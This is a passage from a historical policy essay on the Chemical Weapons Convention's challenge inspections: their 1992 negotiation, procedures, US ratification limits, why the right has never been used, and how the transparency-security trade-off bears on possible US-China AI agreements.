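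The delegates asked von Wagner to put the results of the negotiations into a chairman's draft, and where they still disagreed, he wrote a compromise. He gave his reasons on 26 June in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992). It describes the rival positions without naming the governments that held them, although earlier papers make some of those governments easy to recognise.

Some delegations wanted to give the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others 72 hours, and a third group 144 hours. Someone had also suggested six months. Von Wagner allowed up to 48 hours if the state accepted the request as it stood, which he expected to be the normal case, and up to 120 hours if it did not. The longer limit is closer to 144 hours than to 72, so the governments that wanted fast inspections gave up more on timing.

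They gained more on access. One group had wanted to let the inspected state, in exceptional cases, offer only an overflight, which was essentially the American position. Von Wagner left out the clause with the four methods. The largest American concession was that an overflight survived only as an extra, which the inspected state may grant if the inspectors ask for it.

The United States also got a way to limit sample analysis, which probably made this easier to accept. In the January draft, a bracketed phrase would have limited the analysis to tests for particular elements. The final text instead lets the inspected state limit it to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. An inspector could therefore test the air in a stealth workshop for nerve agent without getting a list of the resins and hardeners in it. This addressed the Pentagon's fear about stealth materials, but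 it meant inspectors might miss an unlisted agent.

One group wanted an inspection to go ahead only if two-thirds of the Executive Council voted for it. China had proposed something similar in 1990, when it asked for a political body to examine every request. Other delegations thought that only a unanimous Council should be able to stop an inspection. Von Wagner's compromise let each inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council voted against it within 12 hours. This protected governments that feared harassment from absurd requests, without letting them delay a serious inspection while the accused state emptied the site.

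Some delegations saw a foreign official at a secret site as an infringement of their sovereignty, so von Wagner made the observer's presence subject to the inspected state's agreement. Some governments had also wanted a formal vote on guilt after each inspection. He left it out because other governments could use it as a public verdict. Those who wanted a quota on the number of inspections did not get one. Opponents argued that a quota would turn an exceptional measure into a normal one.

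Von Wagner asked governments to judge the treaty as a single package, and some gained from provisions outside challenge inspection. Russia's foreign minister, for example, had warned in February that his country might not be able to destroy its stockpile within ten years, and the draft now allowed an extension under strict conditions. At the end of June the delegates still disagreed about some details of challenge inspection, checks on ordinary chemical plants, export controls between members and the lists of chemicals.

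A further revision, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), followed on 10 August. China or any other member could still have blocked it under the consensus rule, but none did. The Conference sent the text to the United Nations when its session ended on 3 September 1992 (Conference on Disarmament, 1992), though some later accounts wrongly give the year as 1991. The General Assembly endorsed the text on 30 November, and both China and the United States signed it in Paris in January 1993.

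### Article IX: how to ask for an inspection

The basic right is in Article IX, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reproduces in full. Any member may request an inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory, or anywhere else under that member's control. The other member must permit it, whether the site is public or private, and whether or not the government has declared it.

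The accusing state has duties too. It must keep its request within the scope of the treaty, say which rule it thinks the other state has broken, supply the information behind its concern, and avoid unfounded requests. The treaty encourages governments to try to settle a doubt by asking questions first, but doesn't require this before they request an inspection.

The request goes simultaneously to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that runs the treaty. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and immediately starts preparing an inspection team. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Its discussions may not delay the team.

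The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, not just of those voting, vote to stop it. Neither the accusing nor the accused state may take part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain, are absent or vote for it. In practice, a government with a few allies on the Council could be confident that its request would not be blocked.

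After the inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report. It considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay part of the cost. Every member of the treaty receives the report.

### Part X: getting to the site and inside it

Part X of the Verification Annex, an attachment with the same legal force as the treaty, sets out the detailed procedure. The full text is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

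An accusing state can withhold the exact location at first. Its request must name the country, the airport where inspectors will arrive, and the size and type of the site. The inspected state must learn the location at least 12 hours before the team is due to land. Before making the request, the accuser may ask the Director-General whether inspectors are available, so that it doesn't reveal its suspicion weeks before anyone can act on it.

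The accusing state also draws the requested perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the inspected state objects, it can propose another perimeter within 24 hours of the team's landing. Its proposal must include the whole of the original area and should normally stay close to the original line. The team must be at one of the two perimeters within 36 hours of landing. If the two sides still disagree, they can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours more, after which the inspected state's perimeter becomes final.

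Those two periods add up to 108 hours, which is also the limit for letting inspectors into the area they asked for. Adding the 12 hours of warning before the landing gives the 120 hours in von Wagner's note. The deadlines are shorter at sites the state has already declared. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and, at most declared plants and depots, must be let in within three hours of arriving there.

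An inspection may last up to 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. The 84 hours start when inspectors get access. Under the January 1992 draft, they would have started when inspectors reached the site, so the inspected state could have used up most of the time by arguing over access.

The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take into account any constitutional obligations about property rights or searches and seizures, and it may take the measures needed to protect national security. It may not use either qualification to hide a violation.

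The wording of the constitutional clause suggests that it was written with the American Fourth Amendment in mind. It is narrower than the version in the January draft, which would have let a state take account of its "legal obligations" in general. Under that version, a government could have passed an ordinary law closing a building and then cited it to the inspectors. Changing a constitution is much harder. But under the final clause, an American judge could still keep inspectors out of private property by refusing a warrant.

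The permitted protective measures come almost entirely from the British trials. Staff may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to listed chemicals. They may limit inspectors to a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a sensitive building, of the inspectors' choosing. In exceptional cases they may admit only individual inspectors to some parts of the site. The host can also propose other measures.

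A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern another way. It must also try to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Von Wagner wrote in his note that even in exceptional cases "at least individual inspectors must be given access", which would mean that a government could not keep everyone out of a room. The drafters also dropped a bracketed phrase from the January text about objects "to which access has been denied". But the treaty makes individual access an option for the host, not a required minimum. The host and the inspectors negotiate over each place, and nobody can decide the matter if they fail to agree. A host that insisted on national security could probably keep everyone out of a room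 if it accepted a bad report.

British trials suggest that a country would rarely need to refuse inspectors all access to a building. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the Foreign Office's John Walker concluded from trials at British government sites that no building is too sensitive to give inspectors some form of access.

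### One request at an aircraft plant

Suppose a company makes wings for a secret aircraft at an undeclared plant. Another government believes workers in a small building by the plant's fence are filling shells with nerve agent. It requests an inspection at eight on a Monday morning, and the inspected state uses all the time it is allowed.

| Time | Hours from landing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
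| Monday 08:00 | −36 | The accuser files its request but holds back the location. The Director-General confirms receipt within an hour. |
| Monday 20:00 | −24 | The Council's time to stop the inspection runs out. |
| Tuesday 08:00 | −12 | The inspected state learns which site it is. |
| Tuesday 20:00 | 0 | The inspectors land. |
| Wednesday 08:00 | +12 | The host must start recording all vehicles that leave the site. |
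| Wednesday 20:00 | +24 | Talks about the perimeter at the airport end without agreement. |
| Thursday 08:00 | +36 | The inspectors reach the host's perimeter and start watching the exits. |
| Sunday 08:00 | +108 | The host's perimeter becomes final, and the inspectors must get access. |
| Wednesday 20:00 | +192 | The 84 hours of inspection end. |

On Tuesday morning the plant's managers begin covering wing moulds and locking up drawings. At the airport, officials object that the requested line runs too close to a building where engineers measure radar reflections. They propose the outer security fence instead. The inspectors reply that they couldn't see the suspected building from there.

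From Thursday, the inspectors and their hosts continue to argue at the fence, but the inspectors can now also work there. They may photograph and film the exits, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may also inspect lorries as they leave. If a lorry carries a secret aircraft wing, the driver can keep it covered, but the hosts must try to show that there are no shells under the cover, for example by lifting a corner or letting an inspector measure the load. People on foot and employees' private cars leave without a search.

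On Sunday the inspectors enter the building next to the fence. If it turns out to be a paint store with nothing secret in it, the sensible course is to open everything, as a well-prepared host would have done on Thursday. The main assembly hall is harder to handle, but the hosts might divide it into bays, let the inspectors choose some of them, and cover the wings in the chosen bays. The inspectors' vapour analyser would report only chemicals on the treaty's lists.

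If the accuser names an observer and the host accepts him, he can follow events from the perimeter and call his embassy, but he can see inside the plant only as far as the host allows. If the host refuses him, the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report. They must also assess in the report how much access and cooperation they received, and send the Director-General a preliminary version within 72 hours of returning to their base.

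The timetable depends on the inspectors being able to travel on time. In the fictional case that Tucker's experts discussed, the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors to a chemical complex of about 700 acres. Two airlines flew there daily, with ten free seats each, and no charter aircraft was available, so the team would have needed two days of flights. An accuser can withhold the location during such a delay, but the accused government may already know the site's type and size and might guess which site it is.

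### What a cheater could remove

Most of the 108-hour limit falls after inspectors have started watching the exits, so the time before that is more useful to a cheater. For the first 24 hours, from the moment it learns the location until 12 hours after the inspectors land, the inspected state doesn't have to record anything that leaves. For up to 24 hours more, it may keep the record itself, using traffic logs, photographs or video, and a dishonest government could leave some lorries out. A cheater therefore has about 48 hours before anyone from outside is sure to be at the gate.

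A 100-ton stockpile of nerve agent would make about 75 lorry-loads of shells. The owner would have to send out a lorry every 19 minutes to clear it in 24 hours, or every 38 minutes to clear it in 48. A well-organised army could do that, especially if it had rehearsed, but it would risk being seen, because the accuser chose the moment and might have a satellite watching the roads. A reserve of a few hundred shells would fit into one lorry and could be gone within an hour or two of the warning.

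Once inspectors are at the gate, moving a large stock by lorry becomes risky. But workers could still use the three days of argument that may follow to take apart a filling machine, burn papers and wash down walls. An employee could carry away laboratory notebooks or a few shells in an unsearched car.

Nerve agent leaves lasting residues, so a factory that has made it is much harder to clean, and inspectors can sample the drains and soil outside while they wait. A cheater would therefore have a fair chance of saving a stockpile but a poor chance of hiding a production line that had run recently, unless its chemists were very thorough. The rules would also do little to stop a government that moved its shells every month and kept them away from sites that foreign intelligence was likely to know about.

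### How contemporaries judged the rules

American intelligence agencies advised the Senate that a cheater could thwart a challenge inspection at an undeclared site by using the treaty's delays and managed access rules, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). The committee thought that secretly keeping old weapons was probably the easiest serious violation, because it required little more than a storeroom. A study by Kathleen Bailey and colleagues, cited by the committee, said that during cleanup, clever chemists might dilute or mask the telltale substances or convert them into less suspicious ones.

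The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the government body responsible for arms control policy, largely agreed that the United States would be poor at detecting cheating, but it made a milder claim about inspections. It thought a cheater could deny inspectors only "definitive evidence", and only by abusing the managed access rules. This difference matters because other governments can act on less than proof.

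Both sides drew on the experience of the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel Karen Jansen, who had led one of their teams, argued that getting into a site mattered more than surprise. Iraq had months to clean up the places inspectors were obviously going to visit, but the inspectors still found violations. In one case they found machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul. She wrote that trained inspectors can tell when something is wrong, and that the inspected state must then explain it.

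The intelligence agencies drew the opposite lesson in their joint estimate. Inspectors in Iraq could take photographs and samples without restriction and return as often as they liked, yet they were unlikely ever to get an accurate count of its chemical weapons. Inspectors with the weaker powers in the treaty would do worse.

The agencies judged inspections by whether they gave a complete account of a country's weapons, while Jansen judged them by whether they found enough evidence to show that it was cheating. Her standard is fairer, because that is all a challenge inspection is for. But her evidence applies only partly to the treaty, because the teams in Iraq could return repeatedly to a defeated country, while an OPCW team has 84 hours and a host that may lawfully cover things up.

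The Clinton administration conceded that a violator was unlikely to let inspectors find a "smoking gun" under any system. It expected to learn more from the inspectors' account of how the host had behaved. That expectation is more plausible under the treaty than it would have been under the July 1991 paper, which made refusal routine. The treaty gives an honest government many ways to let inspectors in safely, so keeping them out altogether is more suspicious.

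Others were disappointed for different reasons. At a British seminar in September 1992, recorded in *Wilton Park Arms Control Seminars, III* (1992), a speaker on Russian views called the challenge provisions "weakened" and thought that, as a result, the treaty's expensive monitoring of declared weapons and factories might be overdone. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a conservative critique whose subtitle calls the ban an illusory search for a panacea, acknowledged that the ban would have stronger verification than the biological weapons treaty. This was a small concession, since the biological weapons treaty had no inspections at all.

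### The three texts compared

| | American proposal, 1984 | July 1991 paper | Treaty, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Military and other government-owned or government-controlled sites | Any site | Any site |
| Notice before access | 24 hours from the request, by the Soviet account | Up to about a week | At most 108 hours after inspectors land, or 120 after the state learns the location |
| Perimeter | None mentioned in Bush's speech | Negotiated for up to six and a half days, with the inspected state's approval required | The inspected state's line wins after 72 hours at the site, but must enclose the whole requested area |
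| Refusal | None | The inspected state may keep inspectors out of buildings or areas if it offers other means | The state can't refuse the inspection, but may limit access to particular places |
| Burden of proof | The accuser need give no reason, by the Soviet account, and inspectors see for themselves | The accuser specifies the violation, and the host makes "every reasonable effort" to answer it | The accuser supplies its information, and the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it complies |

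The treaty is closer to the American position of July 1991 than to that of 1984. The waiting time is five days, compared with a week in the 1991 paper and a day in the 1984 position. The negotiated perimeter, the inspection plan and the host's duty to make a reasonable effort all come from the paper or closely resemble its provisions. The Clinton administration told the Senate committee that the final system "largely reflects the regime proposed by the U.S.", which is accurate on procedure.

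It is misleading on access, which had caused most of the anger in Geneva. A host can no longer satisfy the treaty by offering a flight over the site or a viewing platform instead of entry, and must provide some access within the area that the accuser marked out. On this point the treaty is closest to the British scheme of 1989 and 1990, but the British rule was firmer. It gave inspectors a real choice of where to look, while the treaty lists that choice among the methods a host may use and leaves the percentage of buildings to negotiation.

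## American limits after signature and a right never used, 1993 to 2026

President Clinton sent the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Senate in November 1993, but the Senate didn't approve it until 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Senators had planned to vote in September 1996. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) recommended approval on 11 September, with 7 conditions and 11 declarations. On the same day, the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, warned senators against "illusory" arms deals, and the White House, unsure it had the votes, withdrew the treaty. Dole endorsed the treaty just before the 1997 vote, and it passed by 74 to 26, with 67 votes needed.

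To get those votes, the administration had accepted a long list of conditions, two of which restricted inspections of American sites. In 1998 Congress went further and passed a law letting the president refuse a challenge inspection, a right the United States had given up during the talks in Geneva.

### Too weak and too intrusive

Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona argued that the treaty was too weak. According to the Congressional Record (1997), he said that nobody expected inspectors to catch every violation, but that this treaty was not even "effectively verifiable". He quoted the intelligence agencies' warning that a determined state could thwart a challenge inspection. He also said that nine of the 14 countries suspected of having chemical weapons had not signed, and that the treaty set no definite punishment for countries that signed and then cheated.

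Kyl also objected to the administration's slogan that the treaty had "Made in America" written all over it, saying that the Reagan administration had wanted something very different. He was right about inspections, since the 1984 draft had no managed access.

The Congressional Research Service (2003), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that supporters and opponents of the treaty largely agreed that inspectors could not detect all secret production or storage. Opponents concluded that the treaty would create a false sense of security. Supporters answered that the risk of exposure by a challenge inspection might still deter a government from cheating, and that without the treaty there would be no inspections and no violation to expose.

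Critics complained that foreign inspectors could enter private American plants and learn trade secrets. Supporters replied that many firms handled too little of the listed chemicals to report anything, and that others would have to fill in only a one-page form. The main trade associations for chemicals and pharmaceuticals endorsed the treaty's confidentiality rules and supported ratification. By late 2003 the government had prosecuted nobody for leaking information from an inspection, although a company might never discover such a leak.

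Fixing one of these complaints would worsen the other, because anything that lets inspectors see more in Iran also lets them see more in Ohio. A senator could still consistently make both by judging that inspections would reveal a lot about honest companies and very little about cheats. But the Senate had no power to widen access to foreign sites, so its conditions on inspections protected American ones.

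### Warrants and samples

The resolution of ratification reached the Senate floor with 33 conditions. The White House and Senate leaders had agreed on 28, and senators struck the other five.

Under Condition 28, if the owner of a site objects to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant. The warrant must be based on probable cause and sworn evidence, and must describe the particular place and the things to be seized. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, an administrative warrant from a magistrate is enough.

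The treaty lets a state take account of its constitutional obligations on searches, so this condition is fairly easy to defend. But the Senate set a higher standard than the administrative probable cause that Stockton's study had thought sufficient. That could cause trouble, because the treaty requires only a "concern" about compliance from the accusing state, which, as Tucker reports, need not reveal its sources. American officials might therefore need a foreign government's evidence to persuade a judge, and that government could refuse to share it. If a site has three owners and all of them object, the officials need three warrants. Most other countries' laws don't require a magistrate's warrant.

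Condition 18 forbids anyone to send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The treaty allows inspectors to have samples analysed at off-site laboratories approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They often need to, because they can analyse so few on site. According to Tucker, OPCW staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most about seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. The team would have to take them at least 48 hours before the end of the 84-hour inspection to be sure of having the results before it left.

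The ban does protect secrets. A host can limit what inspectors' instruments report on site, but it has less control over a foreign laboratory, which could identify everything in a sample, including the resins and hardeners used in stealth aircraft. An American laboratory could still do the analysis. Smithson objected that other governments would not trust the United States to analyze its own samples, just as Washington would not trust a suspected violator to do so.

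Some officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory to use both in the United States and in suspect countries. Smithson thought this unlikely to work because the treaty's members had not approved such equipment, and several had already voted to make the inspectors' instruments less capable.

### The president's power to refuse

Congress put both limits on inspections into the treaty's implementing law, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998 as part of a huge spending bill. Levy (1999) wrote in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* that the White House had let the exemptions pass without a fight.

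The 1998 law allows the president to refuse outright a challenge inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", and requires nothing in return. This goes further than the American paper of July 1991, which obliged a host to try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

Other parts of the law also favoured the inspected side. Stockton's study had recommended that contractors doing secret work waive their Fourth Amendment rights, but Congress forbade officials to require this. It adopted another of the study's ideas, a procedure for companies to claim compensation if inspectors caused them to lose a trade secret.

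Levy and Smithson both argued that the president's power to refuse an inspection contradicts the treaty, which obliges every member to accept a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. They were right about the text, which lets a host limit access for national security reasons only after the inspectors arrive. The law therefore permits a violation, but the United States would not commit one until a president used the power.

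The Clinton administration's defenders said the clause was standard wording to guard against frivolous requests, and that no president would ever invoke it. The first defence is weak because the treaty already has safeguards against them. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, answered the second by saying that if the government never meant to use the power, including it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

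Smithson found that the American chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions. As in 1991, the government was protecting its own secrets more than those of the companies.

### Did other countries copy the United States?

Two countries told José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, that they would adopt the same ban on sending samples abroad. Smithson, citing a May 1998 New York Times report, does not name them. Other states were also predicted to copy the president's power to refuse challenge inspections, but neither Smithson nor the Congressional Research Service identifies one that did.

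There is better evidence that other countries copied American behaviour during routine inspections. In 1997, inspectors arrived at an American site with the wrong plug adapter. Their escorts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one at a nearby shop, because the treaty's members had not approved a borrowed or newly bought adapter as inspection equipment. American officials also resisted tagging munitions, which helps inspectors track them until they are destroyed, and refused to let inspectors weigh containers of chemical agent. People familiar with the inspections told Smithson that the United States was consistently graded "good" for cooperation, the lowest of three grades.

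Russia and South Korea then repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting tagging, sampling and analysis, and India objected to weighing equipment. Smithson feared a domino effect. India may have had the idea independently, but Indian officials sat on the Executive Council and had seen the terms the United States had obtained. These disputes concerned weapons that the United States had declared and was going to destroy anyway, so it had little reason to be difficult. One person who knew the inspections well said that American officials treated every inspection as if it were a challenge inspection.

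### Nearly thirty years without a challenge

No challenge inspection has ever taken place. In July 2025 the Director-General told the Executive Council that no member had requested one since the treaty entered into force in 1997 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). The organisation's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) records 229 inspections that year, 200 of them at industrial sites, and no request for a challenge inspection. As of June 2026, the right had "not yet been exercised", according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

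The inspectors still practise challenge inspections, and in May 2025, 13 of them worked through complex scenarios in Slovakia with live chemical agents. But inspectors normally serve for at most seven years, so any team sent on the first real challenge inspection will know the procedure only from exercises. Many governments are also unprepared. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had still not named an airport where inspectors could arrive, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies for inspectors to use.

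Governments have had plenty of suspicions in that time:

**Iran.** By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty. In January of that year John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections were an "indispensable tool" and might in some cases be the best way to settle such concerns. At a conference of the treaty's members in April 2003, another American official, Stephen Rademaker, accused Iran and Sudan of violations but asked for no formal action. When others asked why, the American delegation replied that a challenge inspection would be ineffective at finding illicit weapons and could falsely clear a guilty state. Stricker (2026), in *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, writes that the United States, Israel and several Western allies believe Iran has long had an illegal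 programme, and that several groups accuse it of using poisonous chemicals against protesters in January 2026.

A State Department report of August 2003 said that China had an active weapons research programme and possibly a stockpile, and that Russia's declarations were incomplete. Rademaker had mentioned neither country in his speech that April.

**The United States.** Cuba accused it of breaking the treaty at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Cuba did not request an inspection either.

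**Syria.** In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a block of flats in the rebel-held town of Douma, killing about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called a challenge inspection after this attack "uncharted territory". The OPCW instead relied on special missions that its members had set up to check Syria's declaration and investigate attacks.

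In March 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, one of the family that Mirzayanov had helped to expose in 1992. In August 2020, a similar substance poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who was later treated in Berlin. Britain and Germany blamed the Russian state and called in OPCW experts to confirm what the poison was, but neither country requested a challenge inspection in Russia.

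A challenge over Salisbury would have been difficult in any case. Britain would have had to name a site, and a laboratory making a few grams of poison could fit into one room. The managed access rules also let a host restrict sample analysis to the chemicals listed in the treaty, and members did not add Novichok agents to the lists until 2019. Russia could therefore have followed the rules and still prevented inspectors from identifying the poison.

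### Why nobody has used it

The most flattering explanation is that fear of a challenge inspection deterred states from cheating, which would leave nothing to inspect. By July 2023 the eight states that had declared stockpiles had destroyed all of them, about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous category, which fits this explanation. But routine international inspectors verified that destruction, and most of these states might have carried it out without any threat of a challenge.

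Deterrence also can't explain the cases above. If it had worked everywhere, governments would have had no reason to accuse anyone, yet the United States accused four members in one report and challenged none. Syria is the clearest failure. After President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities let the OPCW search places the old government had never declared. According to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a team that went there in May 2026 found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Syria had belonged to the treaty since 2013, and for eleven years the possibility of a challenge did not persuade Assad's government to declare these weapons.

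In 2003 the Americans said they had not used their right to request an inspection because they feared a false negative. The fear is reasonable, though a clean inspection should change a well-informed accuser's mind very little. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a rival is cheating, and that inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of finding evidence if the rival were. After they find nothing, the government should still be 74 percent sure. A neutral government that started at 30 percent should fall only to 23. But other countries may treat "nothing found" as an acquittal, and the accuser would then struggle to get support for sanctions. The American explanation also contradicts what the Clinton administration told the Senate, that inspectors would learn a good deal from the host's behavior even if they found no weapons.

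The reciprocity problem also arises here, because a challenged state might retaliate by requesting an inspection of its own. Tucker lists fear of this among the considerations that would influence any request, along with the need to protect intelligence sources. If the United States had challenged Iran, Iran could have demanded to see an American weapons laboratory a week later. The president would then have had to admit the inspectors or use the 1998 law to refuse them, publicly breaking the treaty. Fear of retaliation is a very plausible motive for not making a request, but governments seldom admit to it, and no American official is on record as giving it.

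The Director-General gave a more practical explanation, writing that members have asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions instead because of the kind of threats they now face. Such missions are quicker to arrange and cause less offence. The OPCW has carried them out in Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine asked for help after a suspected gas attack, and two laboratories found the riot-control agent CS in samples that Ukraine had collected.

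These missions are a good substitute when the host wants the inspectors there. The OPCW visited a Syrian military base in January 2026, having postponed the visit in 2025 because the area was unsafe. It had asked the Syrians to leave some undeclared items, possibly chemical weapons, where they were until then (OPCW, 2026). The new government cooperated, but Assad's might have used the delay to remove everything. An ad hoc mission to Salisbury could identify a poison, but it could not enter the laboratory in Russia that had made it.

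Years without a challenge inspection have made requesting one harder still. When Tucker's 28 experts met in 2002, they thought that one or two challenges a year would be healthy, but that after five years without any, they could no longer be called a normal part of the system. Many countries would take a challenge without private talks beforehand as an insult, although such talks would give a violator time to clean up. Kyl had predicted something like this in 1997, saying that governments overlook treaty violations when they have "bigger fish to fry" with the country concerned.

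States have probably left the right unused less because it deters cheating than because the accuser has little to gain. A challenge would cause a diplomatic crisis, reveal some of the accuser's intelligence and perhaps prompt a retaliatory inspection, and the rules agreed in 1992 give a careful cheat a fair chance of passing. The United States did much to weaken those rules, so it was partly responsible for the problem when it complained in 2003 that challenge inspections wouldn't work. The right may still make some governments more cautious, but a state has less reason to worry after watching its rivals leave it unused for almost thirty years.

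### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The United States faced a similar choice over germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and in 1995 a group of its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. Levy describes an American government divided from the start. Clinton called for inspections, while the Commerce and Defense departments doubted that inspections would catch anyone and worried about false accusations against companies. The American position announced in January 1998 allowed challenge inspections only if the new organisation's governing body approved each one. China had asked for much the same thing in the chemical talks in 1990.

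On 25 July 2001, ten years after the American paper on challenge inspection, the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft biological weapons protocol. Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that the United States could not support the text even with changes. The State Department's International Information Programs published his speech in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001).

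Several of Mahley's reasons matched those of 1991. He said that inspections would endanger national security secrets. He was particularly concerned about American work on defences against germ weapons, which he called the most extensive programme of its kind that any participant had described. He argued that if the protocol made states declare only some of their defensive work, a cheat could hide a weapons programme in the rest. If it made them declare all of it, the risk to American secrets would be "truly unbearable". He also cited the Constitution and the need to win over the Senate, as American officials had done in the chemical talks.

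Trade secrets mattered more this time. The chemical industry had helped to design the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the drug companies distrusted their own government. In the early 1990s the government had let Russian delegations into two American commercial plants, over the industry's objections, as part of an exchange with Britain and Russia. No secrets seem to have leaked, but the companies concluded that officials would not protect them. Seachrist reported that under Clinton the industry's associations opposed "clarification visits", in which inspectors would clear up doubts about a company's declaration. But the associations accepted challenge inspections, provided that a tribunal first found good reason for suspicion. Both industries therefore objected less to challenge inspections than the government did.

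In 1991 American officials had objected only that inspections revealed too much. Mahley's main argument, which was new, was that inspections would not work. He said that his government had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not provide useful, accurate or complete information. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. A germ weapons plant is also easier to clean than a nerve agent plant. Industry officials told Seachrist that workers could remove the evidence by flushing the equipment with bleach.

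He contrasted this with chemical weapons, which he said require a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. The two kinds of weapon do differ, but by less than he suggested, because the Office of Technology Assessment had found that chemical weapons plants look like ordinary chemical plants from the outside.

Mahley also complained that some countries wanted to end the export controls that Western governments use to keep dangerous materials from suspected states. This complaint had little to do with inspections, but it gave the administration another reason to reject the whole text. In 1991, an earlier administration had instead proposed a weaker text and kept negotiating.

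Mahley admitted that some of the safeguards the United States had demanded "would theoretically allow abuse", but said that the United States did not abuse them and that any objective observer would notice if others did. Clinton administration officials had similarly defended the president's power to refuse a challenge inspection by promising that nobody would use it. But other governments had been more interested in the American rules than in such promises, and two had already said they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad.

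## Why the United States and China would face the same problem over AI

The United States also demanded inspections on subjects other than chemical weapons, and later refused to accept them at home. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the same difficulty has stopped rivals from making many arms agreements that would have benefited both.

An arms race is expensive for both sides, so both should prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong for less money. Coe and Vaynman find that the usual explanation for why such agreements are rare, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look everywhere. States refuse because the rival would also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race, a problem known as the trade-off between transparency and security.

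### A minimum and a maximum of openness

Inspections under an agreement must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no inspection rules will suit both sides.

Coe and Vaynman derive the minimum from a model in which one state may secretly build a weapon while the other watches for it. Leaving out a small discount for time, the watched state can be relied on to comply if:

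[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating: the chance λ that the project succeeds in a given period, times the gain *G* from having the weapon rather than being punished, minus the project's cost *k*. The left-hand side is what the state can expect to lose. *S* is the total benefit of the agreement, and so the most the rival could offer for compliance and then take away. The violation comes to light if the project succeeds, or if monitors catch it first, which they do with probability τ.

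The minimum is sensitive to a secret project's chance of success. As an invented example, let *G* be 100, *S* 20 and *k* 2. If the project has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors need a 33 percent chance of catching it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, with all else equal, they need an 88 percent chance. If the watched state could safely allow only enough access for a 60 percent chance of catching the project, the two states could agree in the slower case but not in the faster one.

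The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors must look more closely and in more places. It is also worse where a state keeps other secrets at the same sites. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm, which is the situation that creates the reciprocity problem.

One of their cases closely resembles the chemical one. Early in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. American policymakers eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA even recommended having no inspections. The two sides agreed only after Washington reduced its demand for access to production plants to a single site.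 The United States devised a sensor for that site that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

That treaty dates from 1987, the year the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspection for chemical weapons. American officials had therefore already seen how such inspections could harm them, but they kept the chemical offer open for four more years.

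### How well the theory fits the chemical talks

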